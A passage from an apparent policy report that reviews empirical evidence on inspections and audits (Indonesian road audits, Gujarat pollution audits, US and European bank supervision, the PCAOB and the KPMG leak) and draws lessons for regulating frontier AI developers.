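But the two lottery studies measure how a visit affects the workplace visited, while the theory is mostly about the threat of a visit. The uninspected workplaces had been in the same lottery, so if the lottery made every hazardous workplace in the country more careful, both groups would have improved equally and the comparison would not show it.

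*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the threat of government audits in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia. The villages were about to surface dirt roads with money from a national programme, typically about $8,800 each. Auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would certainly inspect the road and the accounts and read out their findings at a public meeting.

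To measure theft, Olken's team dug ten core samples in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, then surveyed local prices and wages. They also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost in honest construction. About 28% of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages without the promised audit, compared with about 19% in audited villages. Olken puts the average reduction at about eight percentage points, although one version of the analysis gives a statistically insignificant reduction of 4.8 points for the road alone.

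Auditors did not visit most of the villages until after Olken's team had measured the roads. They also audited a smaller group during construction, and missing spending fell by about as much in both groups. The reduction therefore seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from corrections that auditors ordered on the spot.

Even so, officials who knew they would be audited could not account for almost 20% of the money. In the deterrence formula, the experiment raised *p* from 0.04 to 1 but left *d* and *F* low. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but most were procedural. In 38% of villages, for example, officials had not followed the tendering rules, and in 17% they lacked receipts. Such findings rarely prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The most likely penalty was losing an election. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to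 about 6% in villages whose head faced an election within two years.

The audits also moved some of the misconduct elsewhere. The auditors did not check who worked on the road, and project officials in the audited villages gave more jobs to their own relatives. Olken allows that relatives might have been more reliable workers, but the pattern fits officials switching to unchecked favouritism. A developer that expects inspectors to examine its safety tests could likewise put less effort into security if they do not also check it.

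In the same villages, Olken tried monitoring by residents. Invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40%, and anonymous comment forms brought in hundreds of comments per village. Neither measurably reduced missing spending overall. The comment forms reduced it only when schools handed them out and the village government was not involved. Suspicion-triggered inspection depends on tips from insiders, and this result is a small piece of evidence that a channel for complaints may work badly if the people under suspicion control it.

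### Whether random inspections beat targeted ones

In Gujarat, a heavily polluted industrial state in India, extra random inspections achieved little. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run policy experiments, reports in a summary of the same title that the sample had 960 plants, 481 of them in the group with more inspections. Each plant in that group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, so it could expect about three a year.

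Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, since random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits officials chose. This mattered because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) observed in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment the same team ran alongside this one. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an inspector because *F* was close to zero, so raising *p* with three visits instead of one did little to change its behaviour.

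Duflo and colleagues then fitted a model of the regulator and the plants to the results. They estimate that officials targeted their own inspections heavily. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, the inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, although officials had poor information about the plants' pollution. The model suggests that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. The factor of three depends on the model being right, because the experiment added random inspections to the officials' own and did not replace them.

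American data support the same conclusion. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workplaces on OSHA's lists would benefit most from a visit, and found that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The gains were similar when the researchers trained their models only on data that OSHA would have had at the time, so hindsight does not explain them. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the three researchers urged OSHA to adopt the method.

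The lottery used for comparison was already partly targeted, because OSHA drew only from lists of workplaces with high injury rates. A lottery across all American workplaces would presumably have prevented far fewer injuries per inspection.

Random inspections also made the better targeting possible. An agency that chooses every inspection by its own judgment has little way of learning where that judgment is wrong. If inspectors had always gone to the workplaces they thought worst, researchers would have struggled to tell whether injuries fell because of the inspection or because an unusually bad year had ended.

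Targeting also depends on signals that a firm may control, such as the self-reported injuries OSHA used to build its lists. An article from the Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy organisation, argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, and misses those that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet caused serious harm. The article suggests that financial turmoil or contempt for other regulators' rules may be better warning signs.

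OSHA had some protection against false reports. According to Johnson and colleagues, the agency compared a random sample of survey answers with employers' own injury logs and imposed large fines for inaccuracy. Each year it also added to its target lists some workplaces that had not answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates, to test whether the data were reliable. A regulator of AI developers could likewise inspect some developers that file no safety report or report suspiciously few problems. That would reduce the incentive to withhold information, which was the main weakness of suspicion-triggered inspection in the theory.

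Some evidence supports letting officials decide how to punish as well as where to inspect. Kang and Silveira studied why similar violations of California's water pollution rules drew different penalties. Differences in polluters' compliance costs explained most of the variation, and the preferences of individual officials explained less. They estimate that rigid penalties would raise enforcement costs and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations did the most harm. This somewhat eases the fear that discretion mainly serves favoured firms, though the study covers only one state and one kind of pollution.

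None of these studies supports limiting inspectors to cases where they can show suspicion. The Gujarat officials chose where to go at their own discretion, and apparently chose well despite poor information, which is an argument for giving on-demand power to people who know the industry. The experiment did not test whether they would have done as well if they had needed evidence of a breach before each visit.

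### Who picks and pays the inspector

The team's other experiment in Gujarat dealt with private auditors. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

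Duflo and colleagues assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions to a new system. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these rechecks earned more.

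Auditors reported that 93% of the plants under the old system met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but rechecks at those plants found 59% of readings above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where an auditor might put an invented number to avoid attention.

| | Auditors' reports | Unannounced rechecks |
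|---|---|---|
| **Plant hired its own auditor** | 73% | 19% |
| **Researchers assigned the auditor** | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants they had been assigned to than at plants that had hired them. The reform therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

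The plants also polluted less. When the researchers took their own measurements about six months after the last audit, pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator already had the power to act on an honest report, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants.

The four changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, rechecks or bonuses, though the researchers have weaker evidence that the bonuses helped separately. Some false reporting continued, as the second row of the table shows. Roughly 30% of the plants under either system filed no audit report in a typical year, although the official penalty was closure.

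The two Gujarat experiments involved the same regulator at about the same time. Doubling the number of inspections barely improved compliance, while getting auditors to report more honestly in existing audits reduced pollution. The experiments used different samples and measures, so they can't be compared exactly, but the results suggest that a government with unreliable information may gain more from improving it than from sending more inspectors.

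Private audits of AI developers could have the same problem if the developer pays for them. If Arden chose its own auditor each year, the auditor would have the same reason to please its client as the audit firms in Gujarat had, and licensing or term limits for auditors might not be enough to prevent this. A false report would be much riskier for the auditor if an official repeated one in five of its tests.

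### Whether notice matters

None of these experiments varied how much notice firms got, so the evidence on notice is indirect. The most striking evidence comes from American hospitals, where inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stay for a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during those weeks with patients admitted at other times.

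Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 patients. In major teaching hospitals, the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. Barnett and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of admissions or the length of stays, which makes it less likely that the hospitals treated fewer or easier cases. But they observed existing inspections rather than running an experiment. For teaching hospitals, plausible effects range from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

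If the effect is real, staff became more careful once the inspectors were in the building. Giving no notice stopped hospitals from preparing in advance, but an unannounced inspection can still overstate how well a place normally runs.

In Gujarat, the plants knew the dates of their audits. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could run its pollution controls or turn down its boilers on the day of a visit. The rechecks were unannounced, and half took place within about ten days of the audit. Some of the remaining difference between the audits and the rechecks may therefore come from brief clean-ups and some from invented numbers, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

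The Indonesian villages had far more notice, in most cases close to a year, and Olken still found less theft. The experiment relied on this warning, because an audit could deter only officials who knew it was coming. The warning also did little to help dishonest officials hide theft, because an official who had bought too little rock for a road could not easily put more under the surface the week before the auditors came.

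So advance notice probably does more harm when the evidence is temporary. Suppose inspectors want to know whether Arden's engineers properly review the code that its model writes. Like hospital staff, the engineers may take more care while someone is watching, so inspectors would learn more from a sample of reviews finished before the inspection. Evidence of when the model started work is more lasting, like the rock in the road, so a week's notice would do little harm, provided that Arden must keep its logs and cannot alter them.

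### What carries over to frontier AI

These experiments worked because there were hundreds or thousands of similar sites. Even with more than 13,000 workplaces, the main result of the OSHA trial was not quite statistically significant. If a government randomly doubled inspections at two of five frontier developers, it would learn almost nothing from comparing them with the other three, because one unusual company or a single new model could obscure the effect of the extra inspections.

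Each developer, though, has many things to sample. The Gujarat rechecks covered individual pollution readings, and an AI inspectorate could similarly recheck safety tests, training runs or code changes. If it reran a random 50 of Arden's 1,000 internal tests, it could estimate how often Arden's reports were wrong. It could also direct some checks to wherever its staff were most worried and compare the results with those of the random checks. Over time, this would show whether the staff's judgment was better than chance, as it was in Gujarat.

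A harder problem is deciding what to measure. Serious injuries are common enough to compare, at about 27 per workplace over five years, as implied by the OSHA estimates. Pollution has a legal limit, and engineers can dig up a road to check how it was built. The worst harms from frontier AI would be rare, so a developer with no incidents might be careful or just lucky. Experts also disagree about whether a given safety test shows that a model is safe. An inspectorate could easily end up checking whether developers followed their own procedures, because it can measure that.

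The Indonesian audits suggest that paperwork was a useful guide to where theft had occurred, even though it seldom proved the theft. The share of money missing was about 5.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of improvement in a village's score on the auditors' administrative checklist. Inspectors could similarly use a missing test record at Arden to decide where to look harder.

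The penalties differ too. The Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's electricity and often did, so an honest audit report could lead to a severe penalty. Better reports reduced pollution there, but they might have much less effect on a developer that expects only a fine it can afford.

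## How bank and securities supervisors inspect

American bank supervisors have the most developed form of on-demand access. Federal law lets the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examine the books and affairs of its member banks "at its discretion". Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, may question a bank's officers under oath. Neither agency has to suspect a breach before using these powers. American bank supervisors can also remove a bank's managers or end its deposit insurance, so a bad finding can have far more serious consequences than a fine.

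### An examination from start to finish

A 1991 law requires federal supervisors to examine a bank on site at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and healthy. In 2018 Congress raised the size limit for the longer cycle to $3 billion in assets. Supervisors may come sooner than the schedule requires. The schedule also provides the binding commitment that the theory of inspection calls for.

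*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) describes how supervisors combine off-site and on-site work. Every quarter, Millbrook files a standard financial report, the Call Report, which supervisors use to monitor its condition off-site. During the visit, examiners check that report against the bank's own documents, review its loans and meet its managers. Suppose Millbrook reported that 1% of its loans were overdue. An examiner who opens one property developer's file may find that the bank lent the developer more money last month to pay the interest on an old loan. The Call Report would count the old loan as up to date, even though the developer probably can't repay it.

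Examiners then rate the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS) from 1 (best) to 5. A poor overall rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can stop it from opening branches or merging. Examiners list specific faults as "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if they are urgent, and check later whether the bank has fixed them. If it hasn't, supervisors can ask its board for a written commitment, then issue a cease-and-desist order. The ratings and findings stay confidential, which probably makes managers more candid but leaves depositors unable to tell whether the supervisors are doing their job.

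A dedicated team of supervisors monitors each of the largest banks all year, often from offices inside the bank, and examines one subject after another, such as trading risk or cybersecurity. Some proposals for supervising AI developers copy this arrangement, although it carries a risk of capture, in which supervisors come to favor the company they oversee.

Extra supervision seems to make banks safer. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank can get more attention than an equally large one elsewhere because its neighbours are smaller. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser used this difference to study the effect of supervision. The largest banks in their districts held less risky loans and had steadier results than similar banks with less supervision, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

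### The British ladder of powers

American examiners do most of their work under one broad power. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives regulators several powers, and the more intrusive ones require stronger grounds.

| Section | What the regulator can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| **165** | Demand information or documents from an authorised firm | A reasonable need for them in its work |
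| **166** | Require a report on the firm by an outside expert | A reasonable need for the report in its work |
| **167** | Appoint investigators to look into a firm's business, ownership or control | Good reason to investigate |
| **168** | Appoint investigators to look into a particular offence or breach | Circumstances suggesting that it has occurred |

Under section 165, firms must answer a request for information even if the regulator doesn't suspect wrongdoing. Section 166, which is more unusual, uses an expert, whom the Act calls a skilled person, typically from an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and either appoints the expert or approves the regulated firm's choice, and the regulated firm pays. The regulator's control over the choice should weaken the incentive to please the client that distorted audits in Gujarat, but an expert who hopes for other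 work from the regulated firm may still go easy on it.

Under section 167 or 168, investigators can compel people to answer questions. In a section 168 case they can also question people with no connection to the firm. They need a magistrate's warrant to search premises against the owner's wishes.

This ladder avoids a problem with a pure suspicion rule, under which officials may need access to find the evidence that would entitle them to access. A British regulator that notices something odd in a bank's figures can demand the underlying data under section 165. If the data look worse, they may supply the grounds for a section 168 investigation. The American approach is faster, since an examiner who finds a suspicious loan can go straight to the next file without establishing new grounds, but it depends more on examiners using their discretion well.

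### How securities examiners choose firms

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may examine the records of brokers and investment advisers "at any time, or from time to time". No law requires it to examine each adviser every year, and it doesn't have the staff to do so. In recent years it has examined roughly 10% to 15% of registered advisers annually. If it chose them at random, the average adviser would wait seven to ten years between examinations.

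The SEC therefore mostly examines firms it considers risky. Its staff judge risk from the business details that advisers file, past disciplinary trouble, complaints, and how long a firm has gone without a visit. They also run sweeps, asking many firms the same questions at once, and make for-cause visits after tips. The SEC publishes its examination priorities each year, which fits Lazear's advice for inspectors who can't check everything. After an examination, staff send the firm a letter listing its deficiencies, and they can refer serious cases to the enforcement staff.

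This system failed to detect the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who for years paid investors with other investors' money. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency had received detailed complaints about Madoff and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Staff had been inside the firm and had the power to confirm with an independent third party that Madoff was making the trades he claimed, but they never did so and relied on his own records.

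### When the supervisors left

The clearest evidence that supervision changes what banks do comes from the relocation of a regional body that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which were American lenders that specialised in mortgages. In September 1983, the body, which covered five states, moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division quit. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that two field supervisors remained to watch almost 500 thrifts. Later in the 1980s, people in the industry considered three thrifts per supervisor to be about the normal maximum. Proper supervision did not return to the district for about two years.

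The move had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts, and the rules did not change. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere under the same rules. By the end of 1985, the thrifts that had lost their supervisors had increased the share of risky property investments in their assets by about 7 percentage points more than the others. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, which absorbs a lender's losses, rose slightly as a share of assets, but only because of accounting devices. Without them, it fell by about one percentage point, a large drop for an industry whose capital averaged about 3.5% of assets even on the generous official measure.

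Falling oil prices might have explained these results, because part of the region depended on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this with two comparisons. Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri both produce little oil but had different thrift supervisors, and thrifts in Arkansas took on more risk than those in Missouri. The district's commercial banks, which other agencies supervised, showed no comparable change.

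The researchers estimate, using a calculation they call naive, that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures and cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. Failures in the district also cost more than those elsewhere, partly because nobody closed insolvent thrifts promptly.

Two groups of officials had been overseeing these thrifts. Examiners, who worked for a federal board in Washington, checked the books for compliance but had no authority to judge what the assets were worth or to demand corrections. Supervisors in Little Rock valued the assets and demanded corrections. After the move, the number of examinations fell by 28%, and many of those that remained lasted only part of a day. Almost no supervisors remained, so although the government kept all its legal access and much of its routine checking, it had lost most of the people who could interpret the examiners' findings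 and act on them.

Early in 1986, the other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. That year the district's examiners and supervisors completed more than three times as many examinations as in 1985, took 76% more enforcement actions and sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The growth in risky investments stopped, even though the visiting staff had no previous knowledge of the thrifts. Inspectors from elsewhere can evidently halt a problem, but the visiting staff couldn't undo the two years of bad loans already made.

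### When inspectors arrived

Studies in Italy and Portugal measured what happens to banks that inspectors visit. Both concern loans like the one at Millbrook, in which a bank keeps lending to a failing firm to avoid recording a loss.

The Bank of Italy uses all three triggers to choose which small mutual banks to inspect. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) explains that officials first exclude the banks that pass a standard screening, about half of the total. An unpublished algorithm then ranks the remaining 143 or so. Inspectors visit about 77 of them a year, depending on how many staff are free in each part of the country. Officials add about seven more banks by hand, sometimes after a tip from a whistle-blower. The banks do not know they are on the list or when inspectors will come.

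A typical team has five inspectors, two from the local office and three from Rome, one of whom leads the team. The local inspectors know the area's businesses, and those from Rome make it harder for a bank to win the team over. The inspectors see far more than the bank reports each month, including loan applications, the papers behind each approval, and emails between the bank and its borrowers.

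Passalacqua and colleagues compared inspected banks with eligible banks that inspectors did not visit between 2010 and 2017. Within a quarter of the visit, the inspected banks had increased the loans they classed as bad by about 3.6%, which suggests they had been hiding losses. Their total lending fell by 2.3% and recovered within two years. The cut fell entirely on failing firms, while healthier firms got more credit and took on more staff. Inspected banks also replaced board members and hired more people in their control departments. The comparison assumes that the algorithm chose among eligible banks almost at random. The researchers never saw the algorithm, but the two groups looked alike before the inspections.

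*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2022) studies two inspections of Portuguese banks, one in 2012 of loans to construction, property and related firms, and one in 2013 of almost all corporate loans. Both took place during a national financial rescue and covered only the eight largest banking groups. Inspectors read individual credit files and could question borrowers. They chose most of the borrowers at random, added some they thought risky or important, and used the results to estimate the losses each bank had not recorded across its whole portfolio.

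Bonfim and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from both inspected and uninspected banks to isolate the effect of inspections. After an inspection, a bank became about four percentage points (about a fifth) less likely to extend new credit to a "zombie" firm, typically one whose debts exceeded its assets. Within a year, zombie firms were one to two percentage points more likely to default.

Inspectors made the banks admit their losses but did not order them to stop lending to particular firms. Once the banks had admitted the losses, they had less reason to keep extending the loans. In the 2012 inspection, banks cut zombie lending in the sectors the inspectors examined but not in others. If the inspection had frightened the banks into behaving better generally, lending in other sectors should have changed too. An inspection may therefore improve only what it covers, as in the Indonesian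 road audits.

The Portuguese inspections took 58 central bank staff and 289 outside auditors about 153,000 hours. Bonfim and colleagues put the possible cost at around €10 million, not counting the banks' own time. The two inspections required the banks to set aside almost €2 billion more for losses, so the direct cost was about €5 for every extra €1,000 set aside.

Supervisors can achieve some of the effects of an inspection without a visit. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, studied software that Brazil's central bank uses in supervision. When the software led supervisors to contact a bank, the bank tended to reveal inconsistencies in its reported credit risk and to lend less to weak borrowers. The method depends on detailed data that officials can compare across banks, which Brazil's central bank already collects.

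### One bank, two examiners

Examiners with the same access to the same bank can still reach different conclusions. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a set timetable, so any consistent difference in their ratings must come from the examiners and not the bank.

Agarwal and colleagues used these rotations from 1996 to 2010 to compare federal and state examiners. They found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often. State examiners raised ratings more often, which partly reversed the downgrades. The gap was largest for the quality of management, the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgment. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital.

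Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this arrangement can be defended as a way to save money by pairing a quick check by one agency with a thorough one by the other. The second agency undid the first one's ratings, and state examiners became even more lenient when the local economy was weak. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and a bank that the two agencies rated very differently was more likely to fail later.

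In the study, state examiners seemed to be lenient because they wanted to protect the local economy and lacked money and trained staff. The study found no sign that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. A supervisor can therefore be lenient with a firm without being corrupt, because it worries that strictness would harm employment. An AI regulator could come under similar pressure if its government sees a developer as a national asset.

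The fixed timetable also let banks prepare. They began to improve some of their figures as the federal examination approached, though the effect was small. The true gap between the agencies may therefore be wider than the difference in their ratings, because federal examiners saw the banks when their figures looked better than usual.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank put much of the new money into long-term securities while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the securities lost value. On 9 March 2023, the day after the bank announced that it had sold some of them at a loss, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

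In a review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first and then its own supervisors. The supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming, and when they found faults, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The reviewers had not supervised the bank themselves, but they were Federal Reserve staff assessing their own agency.

The supervisors had the access they needed. The Federal Reserve counted 54 formal findings against the bank from 2019 onwards, of which 31 were still open at the end of 2022. The supervisors failed later, in interpreting the evidence and acting on it.

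Supervisors misjudged SVB Financial Group (SVBFG) partly because they gave its managers credit for good intentions. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes a letter in which supervisors criticised the bank's management of credit risk and its technology, and called its managers reactive. The reviewers thought these concerns could have led to a discussion of a lower management rating, but the letter also praised the managers for being able and willing to address them. The new supervisory team that took over in 2021 inherited a bank with good ratings and was reluctant to lower them.

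Supervisors were even slower to act. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. When the bank failed, they had not yet carried out their plan to lower the relevant rating, and staff were still preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its wider management problems. The collapse came four months after the interest-rate finding. That is not an unusually long time in bank supervision, but customers needed only a day to withdraw their money.

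The Federal Reserve also blamed its own decision to lower its standards and encourage less assertive supervision after Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) disagreed, saying supervisors had been "plenty assertive" but about the wrong things. In the witness's view, examiners spent their time on governance and compliance procedures and issued long lists of findings without ranking them by importance.

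Each account explains part of what happened. Supervisors who made 54 findings were probably not too timid to criticise, and the late finding on interest rates supports the witness's complaint about priorities. But the 31 unresolved findings suggest that the bank did not fear the consequences of leaving them open. In the deterrence formula, *p* was close to 1 because supervisors were always there. The expected penalty was still low because the bank could reasonably expect a long exchange of letters before anyone forced it to change.

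### Changes since 2025

US regulators have since moved towards fewer and narrower examinations. In October 2025, the OCC announced that from January 2026 it would drop the fixed examination requirements for small community banks that its own policies had added to those in law. Examiners now have more freedom to fit their work to each bank's risks. The OCC could not abolish the 12- and 18-month examination cycle, which is set by statute.

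The same month, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to limit matters requiring attention mainly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. In November the Federal Reserve published similar instructions, telling its examiners to put material financial risks ahead of procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut the staff of its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which examines lenders' treatment of customers, had said in April 2025 that it would halve its number of examinations.

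Supporters of the changes make much the same case as the witness in 2023. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that examiners who focus on minor procedural faults can miss the risks that cause banks to fail. Small banks also complain that examinations take more time than the danger they pose as banks justifies. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, who oversaw the review of Silicon Valley Bank, opposed the changes and warned that weaker supervision would let risks build up unnoticed.

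There is a strong case for ranking findings by importance, since a bank with 31 open findings may not know which one could destroy it. A strict test of material harm, which requires examiners to show likely financial harm before they formally raise a matter, is riskier because poor management often shows up before the losses do. Examiners could still inspect on demand, but they would need something like the grounds for a suspicion-triggered inspection before they could formally act on what they found.

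The staff cuts are harder to defend on the evidence. Kandrac and Schlusche, and separately Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, found that banks took more risk when supervisors gave them less attention. Kandrac and Schlusche's figures can't predict the effect of a planned 30% cut at headquarters, because they studied a much more extreme case, in which about three quarters of a supervision division left at once. Sharper priorities might make up for some of the lost hours, but only if the people who know which loans to look at stay.

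## How the inspectors of audit firms work

Bank supervisors examine banks directly, but investors in listed companies rely on two layers of checks. Each company hires a private accounting firm to audit its accounts, and a public body inspects the firm. In the United States that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board and approves its budget.

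The first layer has the same weakness as the pollution audits in Gujarat, because the company being checked pays the checker. The second layer, inspection by the PCAOB, is meant to make up for this. The PCAOB is funded mostly by a compulsory fee on listed companies, brokers and dealers, which the SEC (2026) set at $306 million for the year, so no accounting firm can hire a more lenient inspector. Any law that requires AI developers to hire auditors will also need someone to check those auditors.

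### An inspection from start to finish

According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the board annually inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and generally inspects firms that audit fewer at least once every three years. These inspections do not require suspicion of wrongdoing. Inspectors review only a sample of each firm's work. *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member*, from the directors' association NACD, gives the usual number as 50 to 60 audits a year for each of the four largest firms and about 30 for each firm in the next tier.

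The board chooses most of these audits because it thinks the client's accounts are especially likely to contain a serious error. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* says that it picks the rest at random to add unpredictability. As recently as 2019, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the profession, said that inspections of the largest firms involved no random or representative sample. The PCAOB had begun to study random selection in 2015, when its chairman wondered whether some randomization would show how widespread bad audits were (Whitehouse, 2015). A sample of the riskiest audits can't show that. If inspectors find faults in 40% of the audits they expected to be worst, the share across the whole firm is probably lower, but they can't tell how much lower.

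Firms can't influence which audits the board selects, and they learn of the selections only afterwards, sometimes in stages. By May 2015, inspectors had told the accounting firm KPMG about fewer than half of the audits they planned to review that year, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). Such notice should do little harm, because inspectors mostly review finished audits and firms have to lock their files soon after signing an opinion.

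Suppose an accounting firm has audited Millbrook, the bank that kept lending to a struggling property developer. Inspectors would read the work papers, the auditors' record of their tests and the evidence they gathered, to find out how the auditors checked Millbrook's estimate of its loan losses, and would then interview the audit team. If the work papers showed that nobody had tested the estimate, the inspectors would discuss the gap with the firm, review any further documents it supplied, and put the criticism in writing for the firm to answer.

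But the inspectors couldn't open the developer's loan file unless the auditors had kept a copy. Inspectors see what the auditor kept and what the company has published, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can therefore show that an auditor gathered too little evidence to support its conclusion, but often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong. An inspector who reviewed only the auditors of AI developers would have the same problem.

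The PCAOB publishes a report on each firm that describes the serious deficiencies but identifies the clients only by letter and, usually, industry. Criticism of the firm's quality control (its systems for training staff, accepting clients and monitoring its own work) stays private for 12 months, and the board can publish it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. This gives firms a reason to fix problems, but it also keeps investors from learning about them in the meantime. Some regulators have published less; Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), released its first reports on individual firms only in March 2026.

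### The KPMG leak

Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at KPMG obtained the PCAOB's confidential plans for inspecting their firm. KPMG later admitted the facts in the SEC's order, so this case of a firm defeating an inspection is unusually well documented.

Inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they reviewed in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. To improve its inspection results, the firm hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG. Before leaving the board in April 2015, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the subjects inspectors would concentrate on, and the criteria for choosing audits.

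On Sweet's first day, colleagues asked him whether the PCAOB planned to inspect a particular bank client. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran the national office responsible for audit quality, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days Sweet had handed over the list. It was of limited use in 2015 because KPMG had already locked the files for all but two of the audits on it, so the firm used it to coach audit teams on their answers.

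KPMG had also hired an outside consultant to model which audits the board would choose in 2016, and Sweet helped by passing on what he knew of the selection criteria. A firm that knows how a regulator judges risk can guess many of the regulator's choices without stealing a list, but it can't predict those made at random.

In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry at missing a promotion, telephoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had followed Sweet to KPMG. He read her the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the board planned to inspect. Wada was assigned to a different accounting firm but could still get the KPMG list. This leak was more useful to KPMG than the previous one because it came before the audit files were final. KPMG had signed its opinions on these clients' accounts, but auditing standards gave it 45 days to assemble the files, and that period had not ended.

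Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files of seven banks on the list again and proposed changes to the audit teams. To hide the reason, a partner told staff that the firm was gathering information on all 35 banks for an internal monitoring programme. When the inspectors came, they did not criticise KPMG's audits of banks' general allowances for loan losses, which they had often faulted before. They praised two of the files Sweet had reviewed as especially good work. Thomas Whittle, the partner in charge of inspections, began to worry that the firm couldn't explain a return to poor results if the lists stopped coming.

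The leaks continued in February 2017, when Wada passed on what appeared to be the final inspection list for the year, with 47 names. These audits were still under way, so KPMG had much more scope to improve them. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". But when Sweet warned one partner that her audit was on the list, she suspected that the information had been leaked. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. This report from inside the firm, rather than an inspection, ended the leak after almost two years.

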